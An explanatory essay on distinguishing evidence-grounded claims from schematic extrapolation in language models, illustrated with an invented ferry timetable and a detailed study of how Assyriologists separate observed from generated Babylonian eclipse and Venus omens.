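# Telling Evidence from Pattern Completion in the Claims and Forecasts of AI Models

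## What it means for an output to rest on evidence

Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce statements about particular cases, like a scientist's birthday or next year's inflation rate. Such a statement may depend on data about that case, or it may complete a pattern the model learned from other cases. The two look the same on the page, and either can be true or false, so a reader deciding how far to trust a statement needs another way to tell them apart. Historians of ancient Babylonia face an older version of this problem in collections of omens, which mix signs that somebody may once have seen with signs that scribes worked out by rule.

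The invented table below illustrates the difficulty. It gives the time of the first ferry of the day from four harbours, but Damson's summer departure time is missing.

| Harbour | First ferry, winter | First ferry, summer |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 7:00 | 6:00 |
| Birch | 7:20 | 6:20 |
| Cedar | 7:40 | 6:40 |
| Damson | 8:00 | no data |

A clerk has to fill the empty cell in a ferry timetable. She can copy the time from the summer notice on the quay at Damson, or she can infer it from the rest of the table, where each summer ferry leaves an hour before the winter one and twenty minutes after the ferry in the row above. If both methods give 7:00, a reader can't tell from the finished table which one she used.

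If the time on the notice had been 7:30, the clerk on the quay would have written 7:30, but the clerk at her desk would still have written 7:00. An *evidence-grounded output* depends on data about the case it describes, so different data about that case would have changed it. *Schematic extrapolation* fills in a case by analogy, symmetry or a regular series learned from other cases, without data on the case itself. The *scheme* is the rule or grid that generates the entry, which here is a constant interval of twenty minutes or an hour.

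An output can rest on evidence even if it would have been the same with that evidence missing. If the notice had blown away, the clerk on the quay might have fallen back on the twenty-minute interval and still written 7:00. Her actual entry rested on the notice, because she would have written a different time if the notice had shown one. The case also has to be defined narrowly. A clerk who subtracts an hour from Damson's winter time uses a fact about Damson, and a different winter time would have changed her answer. But her claim is about the summer ferry, and she has no evidence about that.

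Most real outputs mix evidence with pattern completion. A model summarizing a patient's record might take the name of the drug from the record and the dose from what doctors usually prescribe. It is then useful to ask which parts of the claim depend on data about the patient, and how strongly.

### Truth, confidence and citation

Whether an output is grounded and whether it is true are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

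| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence-grounded** | The clerk copies 7:00 from the notice, and the ferry leaves at 7:00. | The clerk copies 7:30 from a notice with a misprint. The ferry leaves at 7:00. |
| **Extrapolated** | The clerk continues the series to 7:00 without seeing the notice, and the ferry leaves at 7:00. | The clerk continues the series to 7:00, but Damson has no summer ferry. |

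Extrapolation is often correct. Planners make timetables regular, so a clerk who assumes the usual interval between departures will usually be right. Arithmetic is a clearer case, since a model that can add doesn't need to look up the sum. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that equation before. Extrapolation becomes a problem when a model applies a regularity to cases where neither the data nor the facts support it, such as when it lists a 7:00 ferry from a harbour with no summer service. This is called *spurious systematicity*.

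An answer can sound confident without resting on evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Each answer was exact to the day, so a reader who saw only one would have had no warning from its wording. The differences between the answers show that the model was guessing, since a model with firm data on a fixed date should not give three different ones. Agreement would have proved much less, because a guess can also be consistent, as when the clerk at her desk writes 7:00 every time. An answer that does rest on evidence can still be hesitant, for example if rain has smudged the notice it is based on.

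A citation is also weak proof that an output rests on the cited evidence. In a task called natural language inference, a model receives a premise and has to decide whether a second statement follows from it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports work from 2023 which found that models may judge by whether the second statement occurs in their training text, rather than by the premise. Such a model could cite the premise accurately and still have given the same answer under a different premise. A model can also give a grounded answer without a citation, by repeating a fact from a training document.

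### Where a language model's evidence comes from

Data about a case can reach a language model's output through the model's training or through its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, most language models predict each word of this text from the words before it. When a prediction is inaccurate, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding some answers and penalising others.

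This process produces a long list of numbers, not an archive of the text. Morris and colleagues tried to measure how much those numbers retain about particular items rather than general patterns. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memory of the strings themselves. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to lose details of single items as they learned reusable patterns. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If their estimate holds for a model of that size, it can store less than 4 gigabytes of details about particular items.

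So parameters hold both kinds of information, and an output does not show which kind produced it. Suppose the training text includes the 31-digit value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later gives every digit correctly may have memorised the number or calculated it. Morris and colleagues conclude that a model can produce a text without having memorised it.

Retrieval adds a second source. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system fetches material when the question arrives, for example from a web search or a company's database, and the model draws on it in answering. This gives the model access to data about the case, including data more recent than its training. Retrieval does not ensure that the answer depends on these data, for the reason shown by the work on premises, but it makes the dependence much easier to check, because anyone can alter a fetched document and ask the question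 again. Most people cannot alter the training text and train the model again, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. This definition is close to the one in the safety report, and it covers the whole "false" column of the two-by-two table. Kalai and colleagues note a common rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. That definition covers the "extrapolated" row instead, including many true statements. If the training data contain no errors, as Kalai and colleagues assume in their mathematics, every false statement is a hallucination under both definitions, because correct data cannot ground a factual error. Real training text does contain errors, and a model that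 faithfully repeats one produces a grounded falsehood, which only the first definition counts as a hallucination.

Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the safety report. They still occur, and greater knowledge only partly prevents them. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked models on a test of factual recall. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate, but the model least prone to guess when it lacked the answer was Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which still guessed 28% of the time. In later results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of that test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. On the remaining third or so of the questions, it either gave a wrong answer or did not give a full one.

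### Babylonian omen collections

Babylonian scribes were compiling lists of omens by the early second millennium BC. Four tablets in the British Museum hold the oldest known collections of omens from lunar eclipses, and Smithsonian magazine's *Newly Deciphered, 4,000-Year-Old Cuneiform Tablets…* dates them to between about 1894 and 1595 BC. Scribes went on copying and enlarging such lists for well over a thousand years. According to the Assyriologist Stefan Maul's chapter *Divination Culture and the Handling of the Future* (2007), one of the main series, on signs in houses, towns and fields, ran to at least 120 tablets and more than 10,000 entries, and another, on the entrails of sacrificial sheep, filled about 100 tablets.

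Nearly every entry has the form "if this is seen, then this will happen." Assyriologists call the sign (the "if" half) the *protasis* and the prediction (the "then" half) the *apodosis*. In one of the eclipse omens in Live Science's *'A king will die'*, the sign is an eclipse that begins in the south and then clears, and the prediction is the downfall of Subartu and Akkad, two regions of Mesopotamia.

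Maul allows that the practice began with people observing a sign, such as an eclipse, and a disaster that followed it. But once scholars had settled on a firm link between a type of sign and a type of outcome, they could construct new omens by applying the rule, and in his judgement the omens from rules "far exceed" those from experience. The scribes seldom wrote the rules down, and students learned them from the constructed entries. Andrew George, who published the eclipse tablets with Junko Taniguchi, takes a similar view of that older material. He told Live Science that some of the omens may go back to a real catastrophe after a real eclipse, but that most of them probably came from a theoretical system. The layout of the tablets fits this, since it sorts eclipses by time of night, movement of the shadow, duration and date. A scribe could write an entry for any combination of these, whether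 or not anybody had seen such an eclipse.

These are specialists' judgements, not counts. Maul himself wrote that a systematic study of the principles behind the omens had yet to appear. Each omen also has two parts, a sign and a prediction, and the sign can rest on observation even if the prediction does not. For example, someone may well have watched an eclipse begin in the south without anything bad happening to Akkad.

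This material is relevant to language models because it is a very large body of predictive text, part recorded and part generated, in one uniform style. An omen has the same grammar whether the scribe recorded it or generated it, much as a model's sentence about a birthday reads the same whether or not the model has the date. Scholars have therefore had to find tests that do not rely on tone to distinguish recorded omens from generated ones.

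The comparison has limits. An omen was a warning from the gods, and according to Maul, Babylonians rarely took the future it described as fixed, because prayers, sacrifices and special rituals could persuade the gods to change their minds. A king's survival after an eclipse therefore did not show the omen to be false, whereas a language model that names a wrong date is wrong. Diviners also did not always rely on a single entry. Anor, in *Foreseeing the Future, Classifying the Present*, discusses an inquiry of 651 BC, in which the Assyrian king Assurbanipal asked whether his rebellious brother was fleeing to Elam. The diviners described about sixteen features of a sheep's entrails, counted the unfavourable ones and based their answer on the total. Anor adds that a sign could reverse its meaning when it appeared with other signs, and likens the collections to a handbook or an encyclopedia.

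A more basic reason for care in calling a generated omen unsupported is that it may not have been meant as an observation. Rochberg (2009), in *Conditionals, Inference, and Possibility in Ancient Mesopotamian Science*, argues that the omens concern what is conceivable and possible as much as what physically happens. If so, a scribe who entered a sign that nobody had seen was deliberately completing a system. Nobody composes a language model's extrapolations in this way, and its users generally want to know about the actual world. However, they can ask the model new questions, which an Assyriologist cannot do with the scribe.

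### Why forecasts are harder to judge

Someone can always check the ferry table by going to Damson, but a forecast can't be checked when it is made. There is no record anywhere, in training text or on a notice, of when the first ferry will leave Damson *next* summer, so every forecaster has to extrapolate to some degree. Some forecasts are still better grounded than others, and two questions help distinguish them.

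One question is whether anybody has tested the regularity. A twenty-minute interval that the clerk noticed this morning in three rows of a table is worth little. If the same interval has given the right time for ten summers in a row, at harbours whose times weren't used to work it out, then 7:00 is a sensible forecast even without news from Damson. The other question is whether evidence about the case changed the answer. Suppose the harbour authority announces that dredging will close Damson's quay until eight every morning next summer. A forecast that was 7:00 before the announcement and is still 7:00 after it does not rest on the announcement, even if the forecaster cites it.

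The Babylonians made both tested and untested predictions, sometimes about the same night. According to Smithsonian magazine, they learned to predict lunar eclipses, and when an eclipse threatened the king, they sometimes put a substitute on the throne to take the gods' anger in his place. The predictions of the eclipse and of the king's death both came from regularities. Observing the sky could show that the eclipse prediction was wrong, but if the king lived, the ritual was credited with saving him, so his survival didn't count against the prediction of his death.

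## How scholars separate observed omens from generated ones

Tablet XX of *Enuma Anu Enlil*, a Babylonian collection of omens from the sky and the weather, deals mainly with eclipses of the moon on the fourteenth day of each month. In *Tablets from the Sippar Library XIII*, Al-Rawi and George (2006) published a copy of the tablet's second half, which a scribe wrote in the sixth or early fifth century BC at Sippar, a city near modern Baghdad. In the entry for the eighth month, the moon darkens on its east side and clears on its west side while a north wind blows, and the points of its crescent jab the sky. The prediction is that in the city of Eridu, the king will die with his family but the crown prince will escape.

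This reads like a record of a particular night and a particular massacre. Five questions help to judge whether it is one:

1. Could the sign have occurred at all?
2. Does the entry fill a place in a grid of directions, colours, night watches or left and right?
3. Does the prediction follow from the sign by a fixed code?
4. Is the entry missing from older versions of the text?
5. Does modern astronomical calculation confirm the sign or exclude it?

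Scholars have to check the sign and the prediction separately. An astronomer can calculate whether an eclipse like the one in the Eridu entry took place, but not whether anybody killed the king.

### Signs that cannot occur

A lunar eclipse needs a full moon, because the earth must be between the sun and the moon. A Babylonian month began on the evening when somebody first saw the new crescent, as Hunger explains in *How uncertain is Mesopotamian chronology?*, so the full moon came about two weeks later. Using a long list of calculated eclipses, Huber (1999) found in *Astronomical Dating of Ur III and Akkad* that about 27% fall on day 13 of the month, 46% on day 14 and 27% on day 15. Clouds at the start of a month might shift the count by a day or two. Yet Tablet XXI, which also deals with lunar eclipses month by month, has predictions for eclipses on days 20 and 21.

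The Sippar copy of Tablet XX ends with a similar case, an omen of destruction from an eclipse on the seventh, fourteenth or twenty-first day. The moon is only about half lit on the seventh day, so nobody saw an eclipse then. The three dates look like a series with a step of seven, and an eclipse is possible only on the middle one. Impossible signs are useful for the same reason as questions about non-existent cases in tests of language models, because neither the omen nor the model's answer can be based on observations of the case.

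An omen can also describe an eclipse too long to be real. The Babylonians divided the night into three watches of about four hours each. In the seventh-month entry of Tablet XX, the moon is half dark in the middle watch and stays in eclipse through the last watch until daylight. The earth's dark shadow never takes as much as four hours to cross the moon. Al-Rawi and George argue that in such a schematic text, a physical impossibility doesn't rule out their reading of the entry.

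Copying errors can make this test go wrong. The moon travels eastward through the earth's shadow, so an eclipse must begin on its eastern edge. In Tablet XXI, the fourth-month eclipse begins in the west. Huber thinks this is a scribe's error and accepts the rest of the entry as an observation. He may be right, since copyists made many such errors, but the same explanation could excuse any impossible entry. It needs independent evidence, such as another copy that gives a different direction.

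Jedael's master's thesis, *Counting Days in Ancient Babylon* (2016), explains the unexpected days differently. Most scholars think that before the sixth century BC the Babylonians began each month by watching for the crescent. Jedael argues that they were already using calendars with alternating months of 29 and 30 days in the second millennium, and that eclipse omens for days 14, 15, 16, 20 and 21 are a trace of such a calendar. Twelve of these months make 354 days, about nine hours less than twelve real lunar months. If uncorrected, the calendar would run ahead of the moon, and after about sixteen years a full moon would fall on day 20 instead of day 14. An omen for day 20 could therefore come from a real eclipse.

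The drift is in the right direction, but a steady drift would also put eclipses on days 17, 18 and 19, which are missing from the list, so the calendar would need another rule to explain the gap. The simpler explanation is still that a scribe filled in a grid without looking at the sky.

Rochberg objects to the word "impossible". In a passage from her 2009 article, quoted in Book and Sword's *Rochberg on Omens*, she points out that no ancient source describes these signs as impossible or absurd, and that this "is our judgement". The omen lists include the sun at midnight and an eclipse that crosses the moon from west to east. Rochberg takes a sign's presence in an authoritative list as evidence that Babylonian scholars considered it possible, given what they accepted as knowledge. Diviners then reasoned from the list as they did from anything else they knew.

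Her objection doesn't undermine the basic inference. Whether anybody saw an eclipse on day 20 depends on the moon's orbit and on how people counted the days, not on what the scribes thought was possible. Her objection does show that we can't conclude the scribe made a mistake just because nobody saw the eclipse, since he may have been completing the system on purpose. The test also doesn't show that the scribes themselves sorted their entries into observed and generated ones.

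### Entries that complete a grid

An omen that describes a possible event may still have been generated from a scheme. All 25 main omens on Tablets XX and XXI concern eclipses on day 14, but by Huber's figures only about 46% of real eclipses fall on that day. If the entries were 25 independent records with accurate dates, the chance of this would be 0.46 to the power of 25, or about one in 270 million. Huber concludes that somebody standardised the date and that "day 14" therefore carries no information. Other details in the same entries could still come from observation.

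Tablet XVII has a fuller grid. Huber reports that its first entry concerns a red eclipse in the evening watch on the fourteenth day of the first month. If the eclipse clears in the west, the king of Amurru will be well, but there will be famine in the land. The next three entries change only the direction and the country.

| Side of the moon where the eclipse clears | Country in the prediction |
|---|---|
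| West | Amurru |
| North | Akkad |
| East | Subartu |
| South | Elam |

The tablet then repeats the series for other colours. A reader who has seen the red entries and one entry for the next colour can write most of the others.

Scribes used the same method for signs on earth. *Algebraic Structure of Ancient Mesopotamian Omens* (Schumann, Sazonov and Töyräänvuori, 2024) analyses a tablet on birds that cross a man's path. The bird is a falcon or a raven, and it flies from his right to his left or the reverse. These two choices give four entries, and each further two-way choice doubles the number. A falcon and flight from right to left are good signs, while a raven and flight from left to right are bad ones. The prediction is favourable when the two signs agree, even if both are bad, and unfavourable when they differ. Anyone who knows this rule can fill in all four outcomes without observing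 any birds.

Colours work similarly in *Šumma ālu*, the long series on signs in houses, towns and fields. In *Plants, Animals, and Bodies of Water*, Hirvonen (2014) found that scholars systematically tied particular colours to good or bad predictions. Ants in the series are black, red, multicoloured, white or yellow-green, and fungus is white, black, red or yellow-green.

The practice goes back to the earliest large collections. In *Early Mesopotamian Divination Literature*, Winitzer (2017) studied omens from sheep entrails in texts of about 2000 to 1600 BC, and traced how the collections began and grew from the way their compilers organised them. His subtitle refers to their "generative and paradigmatic characteristics". In this field, signs have a paradigmatic relation if they can replace each other in the same frame, as left and right can. A scribe who had an entry for a mark on the right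 side could use the same frame to write one for the left. Scribes could therefore use a collection's arrangement to produce entries as well as to store them.

Even a full grid may contain real observations. Falcons and ravens do cross people's paths in both directions, so a patient observer could record all four cases and then arrange them by bird and direction. A grid is stronger evidence of invention when it includes an impossible event. Schumann and colleagues give the example of the sun appearing in the evening watch, listed as the opposite of the sun appearing in the morning watch. They argue that scribes included such signs to cover every combination.

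An entry that doesn't fit a grid may still be invented. Huber considers tablets like XVII useless for dating but sets Tablets XX and XXI apart, mainly because he finds their descriptions too detailed and unsystematic to be pure invention, although he allows that scribes systematised them to some extent. In the ninth month, for instance, the right point of the moon's crescent curls, and in the tenth the two points are equal, neither too fat nor too thin. No simple grid generates these details, but a scribe could have made them up. Al-Rawi and George observe that Tablet XX is especially concerned with how the moon looks when it is at least half dark, and a compiler with that interest who needed twelve different entries would naturally vary the points of the crescent.

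### Predictions that follow a code

Tablet XVII links direction to country by a fixed code. According to Al-Rawi and George, scribes divided the world around them into four quarters: Akkad (Babylonia), Elam, Amurru, and Subartu together with Gutium. They associated these quarters with the features of an eclipse, creating an artificial logic that let them work out new pairs of sign and prediction "without empirical base".

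Huber quotes a report in which an Assyrian astrologer explained part of the code to his king. The side of the moon where the eclipse begins shows who will suffer, and the side where it clears shows who will benefit. The month, the day and the watch also identify victims, and a total eclipse is a sign for all lands. In Tablet XVII, south stands for Elam and north for Akkad. A scribe can therefore write that an eclipse beginning in the south and clearing in the north means Elam will suffer and Akkad will prosper, without having seen such an eclipse or heard any news from Elam.

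Tablet XX only partly follows the code. Most of its entries tell the diviner to keep a particular wind in mind, and an ancient commentary translated by Al-Rawi and George explains that he should base the prediction on that wind. The next table applies the directions of Tablet XVII to the winds in the six months on the Sippar copy.

| Month | Wind | Prediction concerns | Country the code would give |
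|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | North | Mutabal, a Babylonian city | Akkad (Babylonia) |
| 8 | North | Eridu, a Babylonian city | Akkad (Babylonia) |
| 9 | West | Der, a Babylonian city | Amurru |
| 10 | West | Subartu and Gutium | Amurru |
| 11 | North | Babylon | Akkad (Babylonia) |
| 12 | West and east | Amurru | Amurru and Subartu |

The code gives the right region in three cases and partly in a fourth. It doesn't explain the choice of city or details like the prince who escapes from Eridu. Six entries are also too few to rule out chance, particularly since so many predictions concern Babylonia.

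Some codes used words instead of directions. Schumann and colleagues quote an omen from Winitzer's book in which red spots on a sheep's spleen mean either that thirst will seize the troops or that a disease will seize the barley. The omens are in Akkadian, in which the words for "red", "thirst" and the disease are *sāmu*, *ṣūmu* and *samānu*, and these similar sounds may have suggested both predictions. Someone reading only a translation would miss the connection and might take such an odd pairing for a memory of real events.

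The use of a code to derive a prediction from a sign is not evidence that the sign was invented. The Assyrian astrologer was writing about a real eclipse, which Huber dates to 22 May 678 BC. He told the king that he did not know on which side it had begun. Modern calculation shows that the moon was already completely dark when it rose, so he could not have seen where the eclipse started. He had a code for interpreting any direction, but he did not use it to supply the missing observation.

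In The Times of Israel's *Omens of catastrophe*, George suggests that the code grew out of a real coincidence between an eclipse and a king's death. Even if it did, that coincidence would be very weak evidence for the hundreds of entries scribes later derived from it.

### Entries missing from older versions

Scholars can use older copies to estimate when an entry, or part of one, was added to the text. For eclipse omens, they can use the four British Museum tablets that George and Taniguchi published in 2024. The tablets contain 61 predictions, according to Archaeology's *Bad Moon Rising*, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that they most likely come from Sippar. This makes them useful to compare with the copy of Tablet XX that another scribe wrote in Sippar more than a thousand years later.

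Tablets XX and XXI contain long political predictions about princes, the resettlement of cities and the transfer of power from one capital to another. Al-Rawi and George report that eclipse omens from the Old Babylonian period (the first centuries of the second millennium BC) contain no such predictions. The omen about the downfall of Subartu and Akkad, from the tablets George and Taniguchi published, is much more general. The political predictions therefore look like a later addition, even where the kings they seem to describe lived before the Old Babylonian period.

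Later copies also differ from each other. For the seventh-month eclipse, an Assyrian copy from Nineveh has a short prediction that one king will declare war on another. In another copy, made from a writing board of about 1058 BC, the prediction is that people will soon resettle Mutabal at the command of the god Enlil. The Sippar version is similar but longer, and adds the crown princes of Mutabal and Borsippa. In this case scribes evidently felt free to replace or expand the prediction, but they changed the description of the eclipse much less.

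This test is limited because most tablets are lost or broken. Different towns also had different versions, so a late copy can preserve an old entry. A new entry can also record a new observation. Chance is less likely to explain the absence of a whole type of prediction than the absence of a single omen. Age doesn't prove much by itself either. Winitzer's material shows that scribes were already generating entries in the earliest collections, so an omen can be very old even if nobody ever saw the sign.

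### Checking the sky by calculation

Astronomers can calculate when eclipses occurred thousands of years ago. To know whether people in Babylonia could see them, and in which watch of the night, they also need to know how far the earth had turned. The tides gradually slow its rotation, and the effect accumulates. Huber used the formula

ΔT = 32.5 × *t*² seconds,

where ΔT is the difference between perfectly uniform time and time by the earth's rotation, and *t* is the number of centuries from AD 1800. For an eclipse in 2095 BC, *t* is about 39 and the correction is nearly 14 hours. Huber put the standard error at about one hour for that period, which is usually small enough to tell which watch an eclipse fell in.

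Scholars then compare the calculated eclipses with the omen. Huber estimates that people in any one place see about one lunar eclipse a year. The month in an omen reduces the candidates by a factor of about four, the watch of the night by three, and the side where the shadow enters by two. A typical description therefore fits about one eclipse in 24 (4 × 3 × 2), or roughly four per century.

A match therefore proves less the more years the astronomer searched. If other evidence puts a king's death in a single year, a matching eclipse has about a 4% chance of turning up by luck. If the death could fall anywhere in a 20-year window, the chance of at least one lucky match is 1 − (23/24)²⁰, or about 57%. If the year of each death is known but the omen might refer to any of eight changes of reign, the chance is about 29%.

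A failure to match can also be hard to interpret. The second-month omen of Tablet XX concerns the end of a reign at Ur, and Huber found no convincing eclipse for it between 2201 and 1851 BC. This could mean that nobody observed the sign, but he suggests that the damaged description may contain errors.

### The dispute over the falls of kings

Historians would like to use these omens because the dates of early Mesopotamia are uncertain. The four rival chronologies in a table from Utrecht University put the end of the Third Dynasty of Ur at 2053, 2004, 1940 or 1911 BC. If scribes recorded real eclipses that came shortly before the deaths of kings, astronomers could help choose between the chronologies.

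Huber believes that some eclipse omens record real events. His best case uses two omens. In the third-month entry of Tablet XX, a son wrongs the king of Ur, the king dies, and a different son, who was not the chosen heir, takes the throne. Scholars generally connect this with the death of King Shulgi. The twelfth-month entry of Tablet XXI predicts the destruction of Ur, which would be the end of the same dynasty. Based on the lengths of the reigns, the two eclipses should be 42 years apart. Huber found a pair with that interval, on 25 July 2095 BC and 13 April 2053 BC, that broadly fits both descriptions.

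Huber then looked for support outside the omens. Administrative records from the period show whether certain months had 29 or 30 days, and astronomers can calculate what the lengths should have been. He compared 228 recorded months with the calculated sequence at different starting dates. Two dates for the first year of Shulgi's successor, 2094 and 2006 BC, tied for the fewest mismatches, with 83 each, compared with about 111 for a typical wrong date. Only 2094 BC has a suitable eclipse just before it.

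Huber matched nine of the ten omens that seem to concern datable changes of reign, some of them loosely. One match looked wrong at first. An omen about the defeat of Gutium fitted an eclipse in July 2160 BC, in the first year of King Ur-Nammu, but historians credited the victory to his predecessor, Utuhegal. Huber then learned that the two men's reigns probably overlapped, and that one of Ur-Nammu's years was named after the destruction of Gutium. This supports the match, because the evidence came from outside the omen. But this is also the omen in which the shadow enters from the west, which is impossible.

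Hunger, Rochberg, and Al-Rawi and George are all sceptical of this kind of dating. Hunger doubts that eclipse descriptions in omen texts of the first millennium BC can be treated as records of eclipses observed in the third millennium. In an earlier paper that Al-Rawi and George quote, he allowed that real events might lie behind some predictions, but thought scribes could have altered them beyond recognition. Rochberg has shown, as Jedael notes, that some signs and predictions in the celestial omens are entirely formulaic. Al-Rawi and George add that the phrases are general and repetitive and never name a king. They take the absence of these phrases from Old Babylonian eclipse omens to imply that scribes joined sign to prediction centuries after the supposed events.

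This last objection is especially damaging. If an accurate description of the eclipse of 2095 BC survived, but a much later scribe attached a story about a king of Ur to it, calculation could confirm the eclipse but could not date the king's death. Huber's argument requires both halves of the omen to be old and to have belonged together from the start.

Al-Rawi and George also found a problem in the text astronomers had been using. In one version of the third-month omen, Rochberg's 1988 edition had a word that commentators connected with "half". Huber took it to mean that the eclipse filled the whole first watch, and then used that meaning to rule out candidates for the fourth-month omen. When Al-Rawi and George checked the tablet, they found a different verb. In their translation, the moon "keeps going" through the evening watch and then touches the middle one. Even with accurate calculations,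 Huber would have been testing those candidates against a description that was not on the tablet.

The agreement is weaker statistical evidence than it appears. By Huber's own estimate, the best of 5,000 wrong alignments would have about 83 mismatches, the same number he found. He therefore used the omen to help choose the date from a list of 32 candidates. Each had a one-in-24 chance of matching, so luck alone would produce about one match. The match is still some evidence, because it fell on one of the two best candidates and another eclipse followed at the right interval. However, the eclipse of 2053 BC lasted about three hours, while the omen describes one that lasted from the evening watch to the morning watch.

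The eleventh-month omen of Tablet XX shows how much freedom scholars can have when they search for an eclipse to match a text. It predicts that Babylon will fall and Ur will take over its power. Al-Rawi and George regard this as invented history, since no such transfer took place. Huber suggests that a scribe may have written "Babylon" in place of "Akkad". Khalisi, in *The Double Eclipse at the Downfall of Old Babylon*, takes the entry to describe a lunar eclipse followed two weeks later by a solar one. He found seven such pairs in the right month between 1800 and 1300 BC, but none fits the fall of Babylon well. He then tried reversing the order of the eclipses, and finally moved the event to Akkad, where a pair in 2161 BC raised the fewest difficulties. There may be no solar eclipse to look for, because Al-Rawi and George translate the line as an instruction to observe the moon on the 28th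 day, a Babylonian method of predicting eclipses.

Huber (2021), in *Third Millennium BC Chronology and Clock-Time Correction*, called the data "precarious" but argued that their agreement justified a serious working hypothesis. He left out the 42 month lengths from Shulgi's reign, which he thought had separate problems. The remaining 186 gave 61 mismatches at 2094 BC, and only about one wrong date in 10,000 would fit that well. Since he considered 252 possible dates, the chance that at least one wrong date would fit that well is about 2.5%. This is better evidence than he had in 1999, but he dropped the Shulgi records after seeing that they fitted badly, so the odds look more impressive than they are.

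Huber's dates for Ur are still about 50 years earlier than the conventional ones. He accepts that tree rings and radiocarbon from Anatolia strongly support a later chronology for the second millennium BC. The Anatolian dates, his own dates, or the count of years between the two periods must therefore be wrong by about 50 years.

Hunger is sceptical of omens elsewhere in *Enuma Anu Enlil*, but he thinks the dates in its Venus Tablet very likely go back to observations, because many of them match the planet's real movements.

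## A worked example from the Venus Tablet of Ammisaduqa

Tablet 63 of *Enuma Anu Enlil*, which scholars call the Venus Tablet of Ammisaduqa, mixes omens whose dates probably come from people who watched Venus with omens whose dates come from a rule. Reiner and Pingree (1975) published the text from twenty clay fragments in *Babylonian Planetary Omens* and analysed the dates. The copies are late, and a scribe's note on one gives a date in the reign of the Assyrian king Sargon II (721–705 BC), but the oldest observations seem to come from the time of Ammisaduqa, who ruled Babylon many centuries earlier. Astronomers can calculate how Venus moved, so they can compare each entry with the planet's calculated motion as well as with neighbouring entries on the tablet.

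### How Venus disappears and returns

Venus orbits closer to the sun than the earth does, so it never appears far from the sun in the sky. People see it either in the west after sunset or in the east before sunrise. Twice in each cycle of about 584 days, it appears too close to the sun to see. When it passes behind the sun, it vanishes from the eastern sky and comes back in the west about two months later. When it passes between the sun and the earth, it vanishes from the western sky and usually comes back in the east within three weeks.

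Huber calculated that the short gap varies from 1 to 19 days and the long gap from 55 to 70. The short gap is shortest around February and longest around the start of September.

### Observed dates and generated dates

Omens 1 to 9 each give the date Venus disappeared, the length of the gap and the date it returned, followed by a prediction. In the table, Roman numerals stand for months, and the year begins in spring. Pingree calculated the last column by counting 30 days to every month, as the scribe did for the gaps. Where copies differ, the table mostly follows one of them, and it uses a corrected month for omen 4.

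| Omen | Venus disappears | Gap | Venus returns | Then visible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West, XI 15 | 3 days | East, XI 18 | 8 months 23 days |
| 2 | East, VIII 11 | 2 months 7 or 8 days | West, X 19 | 8 months 4 days |
| 3 | West, VI 23 | 20 days | East, VII 13 | 8 months 19 days |
| 4 | East, IV 2 | 2 months 1 day | West, VI 3 | 8 months 29 days |
| 5 | West, II 2 | about 15 days | East, II 18 | 8 months 7 days |
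| 6 | East, IX 25 | 2 months 4 days | West, XI 29 | 8 months 29 days |
| 7 | West, VIII 28 | 3 days | East, IX 1 | 8 months 20 days |
| 8 | East, V 21 | 2 months 11 days | West, VIII 2 | 8 months 23 days |
| 9 | West, IV 25 | 7 days | East, V 2 | 7 months 23 days |

Omens 22 to 33 begin with an appearance instead of a disappearance. The next table corrects four dates that are off by one day in the copies.

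| Omen | Venus appears | Venus disappears | Gap | Venus returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | East, I 2 | IX 7 | 3 months | West, XII 7 |
| 23 | West, II 3 | X 8 | 7 days | East, X 15 |
| 24 | East, III 4 | XI 9 | 3 months | West, II 9 |
| 25 | West, IV 5 | XII 10 | 7 days | East, XII 17 |
| 26 | East, V 6 | I 11 | 3 months | West, IV 11 |
| 27 | West, VI 7 | II 12 | 7 days | East, II 19 |
| 28 | East, VII 8 | III 13 | 3 months | West, VI 13 |
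| 29 | West, VIII 9 | IV 14 | 7 days | East, IV 21 |
| 30 | East, IX 10 | V 15 | 3 months | West, VIII 15 |
| 31 | West, X 11 | VI 16 | 7 days | East, VI 23 |
| 32 | East, XI 12 | VII 17 | 3 months | West, X 17 |
| 33 | West, XII 13 | VIII 18 | 7 days | East, VIII 25 |

The most obvious sign that omens 22 to 33 follow a rule is that their intervals never vary. The short gap is always 7 days, the long gap is always 3 months, and Venus is always visible for 8 months and 5 days. The real planet's intervals vary a lot, and it is never invisible for 3 months.

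The starting dates also advance by a constant step of one month and one day, so the twelve omens cover every month of the year exactly once. The appearances alternate between east and west. Anyone who has the first two entries and knows the step can write the other ten. The rule is strict enough to make copying mistakes easy to find. In omen 22, for instance, the tablet gives the eighth day of month XII for Venus's return, but the rule requires the seventh.

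The wording changes too. Omens 1 to 9 each end with a single prediction. Omens 22 to 33 each give one prediction right after stating that Venus appears, and a second after a present-tense passage about how long the planet stays and when it returns. Babylonian scholars used the form of that passage for explanatory notes. The two predictions can conflict. In omen 30, the appearance of Venus means a shortage of barley and straw, but its return means a good harvest.

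Finally, a line after omen 33 describes the group as twelve omens from a text from Babylon. This suggests the compiler took them from a separate source, and other scribes used the same omens in a handbook arranged by month. The line doesn't show that the omens were generated, because a separate source could just as well have contained observations. But it justifies treating the twelve as a group, and the numbers and wording change exactly where the group begins and ends.

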